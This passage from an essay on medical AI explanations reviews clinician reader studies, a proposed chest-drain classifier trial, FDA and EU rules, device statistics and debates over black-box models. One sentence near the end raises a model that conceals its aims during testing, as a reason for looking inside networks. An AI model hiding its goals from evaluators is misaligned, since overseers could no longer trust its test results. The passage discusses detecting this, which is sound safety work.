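| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | 39% |

This closely resembles the convincing explanation in the worked example. Written explanations had the best overall result, but they increased the benefit of right advice and the harm of wrong advice by similar proportions, so the break-even error rate hardly changed. People also tended to trust a written explanation of a correct prediction even when dermatologists had rated the explanation as poor.

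In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors had a harder task, naming the skin disease in each of 12 images. Without help, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time. The software's advice raised that by 21.5 percentage points, and wrong advice barely changed their accuracy. Xu and colleagues conclude that doctors rely on their training and resist the software's mistakes.

Much of this apparent resistance is more simply explained by the doctors' low accuracy without the software. Each doctor saw two or three wrong predictions. At an accuracy of 11.5%, doctors working alone would have averaged about 0.3 correct diagnoses each on these cases, so wrong advice could hardly lower their accuracy. A doctor who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the software's different wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice without any change in accuracy. Counting how often doctors switched to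 the software's answer would be a better test.

The same problem affects the study's measure of deference, which counts people as deferential if they were right only on images where the software was right. A doctor who ignored the software and was right 11.5% of the time would still have a 78% chance of getting both of two images wrong where the software was wrong. Many doctors could therefore be labelled deferential because they didn't know the answer. This may also explain why deferential doctors were less accurate before they saw any advice.

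The trial can't establish whether doctors do better with a written explanation or with the prediction alone. Written explanations helped least, adding 17.7 points. They came out 8.1 points behind the plain prediction, but the interval ran from 20.7 points behind to 4.4 ahead. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, nevertheless reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone.

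Written explanations may have improved the doctors' sense of when they were right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without any help. This could be useful if unsure doctors ask for a second opinion, although the study didn't give them that option.

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the advice. Half made their own diagnosis first, and the others saw the advice immediately. Among doctors who received written explanations, seeing the advice immediately raised the share classed as deferential by 19 percentage points. The researchers recommend asking for the doctor's own diagnosis first, but the order made no detectable difference to final accuracy.

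### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues report a more favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group had no help. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a short answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a reason for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

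Some of GPT-4's explanations contained errors even when its diagnosis was right, and a few were sound even though its diagnosis was wrong. The ranges in the table cover both correct and incorrect explanations. "Followed" means the radiologist gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4's first choice.

| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no help, in points (95% interval) | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
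|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91% to 94% | 30% |

The step-by-step group also did 7.2 points better than the short-answer group (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues think this is because doctors could follow the reasoning and spot its mistakes.

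The last column doesn't support that account very well. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with short answers. They followed them less often with step-by-step reasoning than with the list of five diagnoses, but that may be because the list can make other possibilities seem unlikely. They were also no less likely to follow a right diagnosis when the reasoning behind it contained errors (94%) than when it was correct (91%). If they had read the reasoning closely, the errors would probably have made them more doubtful.

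Part of the gain came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised the number of patients it got right from 15 to 16 out of 20, which could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. When the researchers looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. They point out that this excludes the cases where advice mattered most, and step-by-step reasoning still did better after they adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct. The trial is fair evidence that the format helps, but it is unclear why.

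The benefit, if real, also doesn't depend on whether the written steps produced GPT-4's answer. A radiologist can check "there are several masses in the liver" against the scan regardless of why the model wrote it. So an unfaithful explanation can help with a diagnosis, though it wouldn't help the radiologist discover that the model was using a shortcut.

### When doctors ignore correct advice

GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists in that trial, so the radiologists would have been more accurate if they had overruled it less often. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health* found the same problem with brain scans. Fifty radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians looked for bleeding on 50 head CT scans under three conditions: unaided, with a software prediction, and with a prediction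 and annotations on the scan. The software's advice was right in 80% of cases.

Rejecting correct advice reduced performance more than following wrong advice did. This may be partly because there were four times as many chances to reject correct advice as to follow wrong advice. Software that is wrong half the time could produce the opposite result.

Compared with no help, correct advice with annotations raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of 1.84 (1.49 to 2.28). A clinician who was right 80% of the time alone would be right about 88% of the time with this advice. This substantial effect combines the benefit of a correct prediction with that of the annotations. To isolate the effect of the annotations, we would need to compare the same predictions with and without them, for both correct and incorrect advice. Clinicians rated annotated advice as slightly more useful than plain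 predictions, but these ratings don't show whether the annotations improved their decisions.

The annotated advice did not clearly save time. Readers were about 1.8 seconds faster per scan with it than without help, but the interval ran from 3.8 seconds faster to 0.2 seconds slower.

Averages can also hide differences between clinicians. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten sonographers to estimate the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. Seeing the model's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations reduced it slightly more, but that improvement could have been chance, and some sonographers did worse with explanations. Ten participants are too few to determine which kinds of clinician benefit.

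One possible reason for these mixed results is that many explanations are no easier to check than the case itself. *A review on artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of fractures* describes an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI when they were simpler than the decision, but didn't help when they were as complicated as the task. For example, a doctor shown a heat map over the upper lung still has to work out whether the lung has collapsed.

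### What clinicians ask for

Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians were less interested in how the software worked than in whether its output was relevant to their patient, what to do with it and how it fitted into their decisions. The AI experts focused more on technical characteristics and performance figures. Clinicians also said they had little legal or organisational support for dealing with errors or uncertain results. An explanation can't provide that support, since a doctor who learns that a prediction relies on a shortcut still needs to know whether to repeat the scan and whom to tell.

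*Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) seems to point the other way. In its study, which used written scenarios, physicians and people standing in for patients both valued causal and mechanistic explanations. The patient group was significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the answer to be different. The two findings may be compatible, because a doctor who asks for a causal explanation may want to know what is causing the symptoms rather than which activations caused the software's answer.

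Clinicians' preferences are also a poor guide to their performance. In Spitzer and colleagues' trial, radiologists rated the formats as similarly helpful, even though they were more accurate with some than with others. Interviews can show which explanations are worth testing, but researchers still have to test them with both correct and incorrect predictions.

### A trial of internal explanations

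The explanations in these trials were mostly heat maps, annotations, similar images and text. Nicolson and colleagues came closest to using an internal explanation, since their model compares each ultrasound image with examples it learned in training. Clinicians have also taken part in studies of internal features, but in other roles. For example, a radiologist checked SAE-Rad's reports for errors but didn't use its features to make a diagnosis. So we can't tell from these trials whether features or circuits would help doctors more than heat maps do.

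A first trial could use a chest X-ray classifier that relies on chest drains. Researchers should confirm that reliance by intervention before involving any doctors, because the explanation that looks best isn't always the most faithful. Yesil Science's *AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* (2026) describes a comparison on images of lymph node tissue in which GradCAM++ agreed best with pathologists' annotations, but SHAP scored highest for faithfulness.

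The doctors would see a short statement, such as "This flag depends mainly on a chest drain. Without the drain signal, the estimated probability falls from 88% to 50%." They could check this statement much more easily than the diagnosis, because the drain is usually easy to see. If the classifier behaved like the toy classifier from the first section, the trial would need all four kinds of patient.

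| Patient | Software's answer | What the explanation shows | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, drain in place | Flag (right) | Mostly the drain, partly the lung edge | Accept |
| Collapsed lung, not yet treated | No flag (wrong) | Lung edge displaced, no drain | Overrule |
| Lung re-expanded, drain still in place | Flag (wrong) | Only the drain | Overrule |
| No collapse, no drain | No flag (right) | Neither sign | Accept |

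In the top row, an accurate explanation could do harm. A doctor who learns that the flag depends mainly on a drain might reject it even though the lung has collapsed. The trial would have to count the correct flags that doctors reject as well as the errors they catch.

Researchers would randomly assign doctors to one of five groups: no help, the prediction, the prediction with a heat map, the prediction with the internal explanation, or the prediction with an internal explanation copied from another patient. They should choose the cases before trying to explain them and keep those without a clear explanation. Otherwise the trial would test only the cases where the method works. Tracing a language model's answer takes an estimated one to two hours, as noted earlier. Even at that rate, explaining 40 cases would take 40 to 80 hours, which is manageable for a trial.

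Having too few doctors is a bigger problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 20% in how often doctors follow wrong predictions, a trial would need about 290 independent judgements of wrong predictions per group. The 30% is roughly the rate with short answers in Spitzer and colleagues' trial. With five wrong predictions per doctor, each group would need 58 doctors, or more if one doctor's judgements tend to be alike. Spitzer and colleagues had about 25 radiologists per group and four or five wrong diagnoses in the two formats with the same follow rate, so they could have missed a difference of this size.

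A useful sixth group would get the prediction and a general warning: "This software often misses a collapsed lung when there is no drain, and raises false alarms when there is one." Researchers would still need to look inside the network, or compare patients with and without drains, to write the warning. But if the warning worked as well as the individual explanations, a hospital could show that one sentence on the screen instead of explaining each prediction.

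## What regulators require and what medical products provide

A hospital can't warn its doctors that a classifier relies on chest drains unless somebody has discovered this. The manufacturer is in the best position to find out, because it has the network's weights. Regulators determine whether it has to look, because they decide what evidence a medical product needs before it goes on sale.

### What the FDA reviews

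In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates most software that diagnoses disease as a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that most AI devices are in the moderate-risk class and reach the market through a process called 510(k). The manufacturer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" in purpose, technology and test results to one already legally on sale. A new kind of product with low or moderate risk can instead use a route called De Novo. A high-risk product needs premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

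A 510(k) comparison can miss a shortcut that both products share. Suppose the maker of the toy classifier compares it with an older pneumothorax detector, and both reach a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% on the same archived X-rays. If the older product also relied on drains, the two would look equivalent, and both would miss the untreated patients. A reviewer could catch this by asking for separate results for patients with and without a drain. This requires no knowledge of the network's internals, but someone must first suspect that drains affect the predictions.

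In January 2025, the FDA published a 67-page draft guidance (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*) that covers the whole life of AI devices, from design to monitoring after release. According to *AI as health care*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FDA increasingly expects developers to describe the model's architecture, test it on representative groups of patients and watch for declining performance. An architecture is the network's layout, such as the number of layers and how they connect. A developer could describe DenseNet-121's architecture completely without knowing what any of its 1,024 final activations represents.

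The head of the FDA's device centre has said that a final version is planned, MedTech Dive reports, and an agency agenda puts it on the "B-list" of guidance topics. AI is also among the FDA's priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

For generative AI, such as a language model that writes its own answers, the FDA has so far published only a non-binding discussion paper, announced in August (FDA, 2026). The paper proposes to assess these models somewhat as medicine assesses doctors. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two stages. The first tests clinical knowledge, safety and communication outside the clinic, and the second confirms performance under real or realistic conditions, which could involve anything from archived patient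 data to a prospective study. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, according to *FDA In Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz. These proposals all concern the model's behaviour, and an assessment modelled on the training of doctors would not naturally include examining the model's activations.

### When a doctor must be able to check the basis

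US law does give explanations a role in deciding which software counts as a device at all. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is exempt from device regulation if it meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance, sets them out:

1. The software doesn't analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
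2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It offers recommendations to a health professional without replacing the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The software has to meet all four criteria. A chest X-ray classifier fails the first because it analyses an image, so it remains a device however good its explanations are. The Alzheimer's model Pleiades would also fail the first, because it analyses genetic sequences, which the FDA counts as patterns. Software that reads a patient's written history and a few test results could qualify.

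To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of the software's purpose, the information it needs, the data and methods behind it, and the results of its clinical validation. The doctor should also see relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected values. The FDA also considers it helpful to show how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a practice guideline.

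That last recommendation comes closest to asking for an account of the computation. It suits software that follows written rules, because the developer can simply display the rule. For a neural network, the developer could describe the training data, the validation results and the inputs without showing which of them led to the answer. (A law firm's commentary, Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), lists AI among the subjects on which the guidance is silent, though the guidance does name AI as one of the methods a developer might summarise.)

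The FDA also considers that software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, because the doctor won't have time to review the basis for its recommendations. Software that estimates a patient's risk of a future heart attack or stroke from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test might be exempt from regulation, but the same software would be regulated if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. Covington points out that the FDA hasn't specified a cutoff between these time frames.

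Another weakness is that the requirement applies only to software the FDA doesn't review. Suppose a program predicts that a patient will die because the record contains an order for comfort care, but displays "high troponin" as its reason. Nobody at the agency will routinely test whether troponin affected the prediction. The FDA suggests that some developers may need usability tests, but these would check whether doctors understand the stated reason, so a clear but false one could easily pass.

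### The European rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no similar exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can check. Under its Rule 11, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is generally in at least Class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess it. The manufacturer must provide a clinical evaluation, manage the risks and show that the software performs reliably.

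The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes AI devices that must be assessed by a notified body. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) summarises these duties as risk management, documentation, human oversight and monitoring after release. Three articles of the Act deal with understanding the AI's output.

| Article | Main duty | Does it cover a typical diagnostic device? |
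|---|---|---|
| 13 | The system must be transparent enough for users, such as hospitals, to interpret its output and use it properly | Yes |
| 14 | People overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and override it | Yes |
| 86 | A person affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Usually not |

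Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, describe any features that help explain its output. Article 14 mentions "interpretation tools and methods" as an example of what a person might use to read the output correctly. A heat map could serve as such a tool, but neither article sets a test of whether the map is faithful to the network. The technical documentation required by the Act must also cover the system's general logic, its main design choices and what its developers designed it to optimise.

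The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers only the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency patient triage and decisions about access to public healthcare. A patient whose chest X-ray was misread could not normally use it.

The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices.

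None of these American or European rules requires a manufacturer to show which activations caused a prediction. Such evidence could still help a manufacturer comply. For example, if a developer finds that its classifier depends on chest drains, that dependence is a known risk of the kind that Article 13 requires the instructions to describe.

### What 1,614 authorised devices disclose

The FDA publishes a list of AI devices it has authorised. A consultancy's analysis, IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), counts 1,614 entries in the update of 4 September 2026. The FDA authorised 42 devices in the two decades to 2015 and 335 in 2025 alone. About three-quarters of the listed devices are for radiology, and around 97% came through the 510(k) pathway. As of September 2026, none used generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved,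 AI-Based Medical Devices*.

The count is approximate. FDA staff find AI devices by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries and product codes, so they can miss a device whose summary doesn't mention AI. Hospitals also may not use a device that has been authorised. According to Harvard Medical School (2026), researchers and companies have developed thousands of medical AI models, but very few have reached real clinical settings.

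The FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* doesn't record whether a device explains its answers. To count the ones that do, someone would have to read each device's public summary. Carey notes in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that the summaries leave out most of what manufacturers submit, so even this count would be rough. The FDA is encouraging manufacturers to add more about AI to their summaries so that it can mark devices that contain language models in a future version of the list.

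Anyone attempting the count would also have to decide what qualifies as an explanation. Computer-aided detection software marks possible abnormalities, such as lung nodules. The mark is useful because a radiologist can check it against the image, but it is part of the software's prediction. Like a heat map, it shows where the software found something but not what it responded to there.

There is also little published evidence about patients. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* reports that researchers searched for studies and registered trials related to all 1,357 AI devices in their sample, which had been cleared by December 2025.

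| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted | 12 | 0.9% |
| Trial published in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated for outcomes such as death or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

Companies led 32 of the 34 trials, and most of the trials measured accuracy. The search relied on links in the FDA's public summaries and on a database of published papers, so it probably missed some studies, but it would have to have missed a great many to change the overall result. IntuitionLabs cites an earlier review of 691 devices, which found that 1.6% reported data from a randomised trial and that manufacturers eventually recalled 5.8%, mostly because of software faults.

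### Companies that study model internals

We can't tell from public records whether probes, sparse autoencoders or circuits contributed to any authorised product. A manufacturer could use a probe to look for shortcuts during development, fix any it found and never mention the probe in a public summary. The commercial work that companies describe is at an earlier stage.

| Project | Reported work | Stage |
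|---|---|---|
| Goodfire and Prima Mente | Traced an Alzheimer's prediction to the length of DNA fragments in blood | Small retrospective test, with laboratory validation under way |
| Goodfire and the Arc Institute | Trained a sparse autoencoder on Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences | Basic research |
| Reticular AI | Steered features in a model of protein structure | Technical demonstration |

The top row comes from the companies' own account. The other two rows come from Contrary Research, which profiles start-ups for investors and tends to repeat what they say about themselves. In the Arc Institute project, the autoencoder learned features for known parts of the genome, such as the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of a gene. The project helps researchers study biology but isn't a diagnostic product.

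The Prima Mente project shows why a diagnostics company might pay for explanations that no regulator requires. According to Goodfire, Prima Mente had thousands of possible biomarkers and limited laboratory time, so it needed to narrow them down before it could validate any and move towards FDA approval. The explanation gave it a way to choose experiments. If the fragment-length test ever reaches the FDA, its accuracy in new patients will matter far more than how anyone discovered it.

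### Access, updates, cost and liability

Most of the methods in the earlier sections need the network's weights, or at least its activations. A company that builds a medical product on another company's language model may have neither. According to Mondaq, the FDA notes in its discussion paper that limited information about a third-party model makes it hard to tell whether an error comes from that model or from the device built around it. Mintz advises manufacturers to manage the risk through contracts. A contract might require the supplier to run agreed tests and report the results, but the manufacturer would have to trust tests it couldn't repeat. A manufacturer that uses an open-weight model such as MedGemma avoids this problem because it has the weights.

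*Updates.* An explanation can become false when the network changes. Imagine that the maker retrains the toy classifier, and the new version computes

$$\text{score} = 1 \times (\text{chest drain visible}) + 2 \times (\text{lung edge displaced}) - 1$$

The new version flags all ten collapsed lungs in the sample of 20 patients and raises no false alarms. Someone has to redo the explanation with every update, because if the hospital's screen still displays the old warning, doctors will read that the software often misses untreated patients, and they may overrule its correct answers.

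A manufacturer usually needs a new FDA submission to make a significant change to a device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes an alternative, in which the manufacturer specifies planned changes in advance and how it will test them. Of 295 AI devices cleared in 2025, 30 had such a plan, according to IntuitionLabs. A plan for a pneumothorax classifier could commit the manufacturer to removing the drain signal after each update and measuring how many flags disappear.

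The plan would have to define that test carefully, because a test tied to one autoencoder feature could become useless if the feature doesn't reappear after an update. A test defined by images, such as those of matched groups of patients with and without drains, would still work. Steering a product by clamping a feature changes its answers, so the manufacturer would have to treat the clamp as a change to the device.

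Contrary Research reports that Goodfire charged $0.35 to $1.90 per million tokens to run language models with access to their internal features. At the higher price, processing a 10,000-token patient record would cost about 2 cents. The larger expense is people's time, which the manufacturer would have to pay for again after each update.

This would affect small companies most. *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a press release from GigHz, reports a study of 1,430 authorisations in which 502 of 740 companies had just one device on the list. The study's lead author founded GigHz. Few devices have a dedicated source of income. IntuitionLabs cites a report that by mid-2024 the US agency that runs Medicare had assigned payment for only about ten.

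*Liability.* An explanation may also affect who is to blame for a mistake. If the software displays a warning that a flag depends only on a drain, and a doctor accepts the flag anyway, the manufacturer can argue that it warned the doctor. The doctor can reply that the same warning appears for nearly every treated patient, so it gave no particular reason for doubt. How a court would weigh these arguments depends on the country and the case. A company that searches for shortcuts also creates a record of having known about them, which could discourage companies from looking unless regulators require all of them to do so.

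### Should the law demand models that people can read?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to adding explanations to a black box, a model that nobody can read. She argues that an explanation matching the model perfectly would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. She also argues that readable models are often just as accurate, especially when the data consist of meaningful variables such as age or blood pressure. One rule she suggests would forbid a black box in high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well.

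The first argument is strong against an explanation said to reproduce every prediction, but weaker against a limited claim about causes. For example, the statement "At the current threshold, every flag depends on the drain" is exactly true, even though it leaves out most of what the toy classifier computes, including the effect of the lung edge on the score.

Whether the second argument holds depends on the task. The concept bottleneck model for knee X-rays matched the performance of an ordinary network, but most diseases don't have an established list of findings. Leakage can also make a model seem easier to interpret than it is.

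A readable model can still be a bad one. The toy classifier has only three numbers, and anyone can see how it works, yet it misses every untreated patient. Rudin's best reply is that a hospital could discover this before buying the model, because a radiologist who saw that the drain has twice the weight of the lung edge would object immediately. With a deep network, finding the same flaw takes weeks of experiments, and the hospital might never find it. That is a good reason to prefer the readable model when the two perform equally well, which is all her suggested rule requires.

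### Does medicine already accept black boxes?

Philosopher Alex John London, by contrast, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that careful testing of a system's accuracy for a specific use matters more than an explanation of how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled explanation of why it helps. Medical theories have also been wrong, and treatments that made sense in theory have harmed patients.

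This shows convincingly that medicine sometimes acts without a known mechanism. But doctors trust lithium because trials measured what happened to patients who took it, and only three of the 1,357 AI devices had published evidence of that kind. London's argument supports authorising an unexplained device that has passed such trials, but not the present market, where most devices have neither an explanation nor evidence about patients' outcomes.

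The comparison with drugs is also imperfect. A lithium tablet has the same composition in every hospital, and drugs' effects vary mostly because patients' bodies differ. The accuracy of a classifier that relies on drains depends on how quickly a hospital treats people, which can change with a new emergency department or shift pattern. A manufacturer can also update the software overnight. Results from one hospital and one software version may therefore apply less well to another than drug trial results would. A causal explanation helps predict when the old evidence will stop applying.

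### A licence for one use

To deal with these changes, Konrad and colleagues propose that an institution license a particular use of a model, keep checking it and withdraw permission if it fails. They use the term "open-box fallacy" for treating an explanation of a model's internals as the deciding condition for using it.

They give two main reasons. The first is that a model can be good at one task and bad at a similar one, so permission for "the model" as a whole would be too broad. In an experiment they cite, AI helped business consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer on a task beyond the AI's abilities. The second reason is that society already authorises experts whose thinking nobody can inspect. A hospital relies on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring of results and the power to take away a surgeon's licence, without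 needing a theory of the surgeon's brain.

The proposal has six components. Konrad and colleagues also graded how well existing US regulation of medical AI provides each.

| Component | What must be in place | Grade for medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | Most real use falls within the authorised use | High |
| Verifier strength | Someone can check the outputs | High |
| Monitoring | A statistically valid plan detects failures after release | Low |
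| Accountability | A named party is responsible | High |
| Contestability | Affected people can get reasons and appeal | Medium |
| Revocation | Set limits and a procedure exist for withdrawing the product | Medium |

Each component scores 1 if it is present and well documented and 0 if it isn't. The overall result is the lowest of the six:

$$\mathrm{VC}_{\min}(d) = \min_i v_i(d)$$

Here $d$ is the particular use and $v_i$ is the score for component $i$. A device with five components in place and no monitoring would have an average score of 0.83 but a minimum of 0, so it wouldn't get a licence. A developer can't make up for missing monitoring with better accuracy or a better explanation.

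Applied literally, the rule would have stopped about 630 of the 692 AI devices in a review that Konrad and colleagues cite. They say that the lack of a prospective study for monitoring after release would block authorisation, and only 62 of the devices' FDA documents (9%) contained one. Some manufacturers may have had plans that these public documents didn't mention. The proposal is also unclear about what counts as passing, because its formula allows only 0 or 1, while its table has three grades and no rule for converting "medium".

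They cite the 53-point gap from the hazard-detection study by Basu and colleagues as evidence that understanding a model doesn't give control over it, but this evidence is weak because the figure compares two different measures. Their main argument doesn't depend on it, since even a perfect explanation of a model wouldn't provide a monitoring plan or a person to complain to.

The comparison with surgeons has limits too. A surgeon's bad habit affects that surgeon's patients, while a fault in a popular classifier affects all the hospitals that use it at once. Colleagues can also watch a surgeon and ask questions. The surgeon's answers may not be the real reasons, but they often reveal a misunderstanding.

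Monitoring can also miss a failure that an explanation would reveal. Suppose a hospital will withdraw the toy classifier if its sensitivity falls below 70%. Over a year, the hospital sees 100 collapsed lungs, of which 80 already have a drain. The classifier flags those 80 and misses the other 20, so its sensitivity is 80% and the hospital keeps it. If the hospital knew that the classifier relied on the drain, it could monitor patients without one separately and would see a sensitivity of 0% after the first few cases.

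Konrad and colleagues could answer that clinical experts should be able to suggest this comparison without looking inside the network, as researchers did for real pneumothorax classifiers. Experts are less likely to suggest the right comparison for a signal that nobody has thought of. The proposal from Konrad and colleagues does include internal evidence as one of four kinds, alongside tests of behaviour, independent review, and advice from experts and affected people. They also accept that looking inside may be the most direct way to detect a model that conceals its aims during testing. They object only to making an explanation the deciding condition everywhere.

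### Reasons for the patient

Many doctors object to unexplained software simply because they think a diagnosis should come with reasons. A patient deciding about surgery wants to know why the doctor thinks it is necessary, and a score of 88% from a computer doesn't explain that. Physicians in the scenario study described earlier also valued causal explanations.

This argument is about reasons for believing that the patient is ill, which can differ from the causes of the software's output. A radiologist who sees a displaced lung edge can show it to the patient as a good reason for the diagnosis, even if the software responded only to the drain. The software's internals add nothing to that reason. So the doctor has the duty to give reasons, and the software's output needs explaining only when the doctor can't find independent grounds for the diagnosis.

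Doctors already use laboratory tests that they can't check by eye. For example, nobody can look at a tube of blood and see that its DNA fragments are too short. Doctors justify these tests by how often a given result turns out to be right. A patient could reasonably accept "of 100 people like you with this result, about 90 had the disease" if the figure came from a large enough group of similar people.

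A general duty to explain could even make things worse. The cheapest way for a manufacturer to comply would be to add a heat map or a paragraph of fluent text, and the reader studies found that people can trust a convincing explanation even when the prediction is wrong. If regulators do require explanations, they would also need to require evidence that the explanations are faithful. For example, a manufacturer could have to state in advance what signal its classifier depends on, and an independent laboratory could then test this by changing that signal in cases the manufacturer had never seen. It would be easier to enforce a narrower rule that requires manufacturers to report accuracy separately for treated and untreated patients and to disclose any shortcut they know about.
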